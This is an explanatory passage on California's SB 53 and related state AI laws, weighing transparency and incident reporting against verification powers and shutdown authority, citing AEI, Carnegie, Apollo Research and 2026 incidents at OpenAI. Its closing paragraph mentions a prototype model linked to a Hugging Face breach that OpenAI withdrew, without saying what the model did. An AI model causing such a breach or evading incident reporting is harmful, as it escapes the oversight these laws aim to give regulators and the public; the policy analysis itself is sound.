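The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these measures lets an official stop a dangerous model, and supporters of regulation disagree about how much that matters.

The case for starting with transparency is that nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too soon, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. The Carnegie group considers the law "a critical first step", but says California must still ensure that it receives enough information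 about serious incidents.

Their report also discusses triage, or how officials sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. Triage does not shorten the reporting lag, but it affects how soon officials act on a warning.

(Several contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, which has to file them. Both did the work before they moved.)

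Critics reply that disclosure without verification depends too much on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Arnold and Llerena support transparency laws but warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, has proposed an incident regime modeled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and sensitive biological research. It is meant to help governments track threats to national security and take countermeasures quickly.

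The events of 2026 support the critics' position on verification. California learned the number of incidents at OpenAI through an investigation, not through SB 53. The case for shutdown powers is less clear, since OpenAI stopped using the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach without an order. A right to demand logs and answers would have been useful in nearly every case that became public, and it would burden a cooperative company far less than a shutdown.
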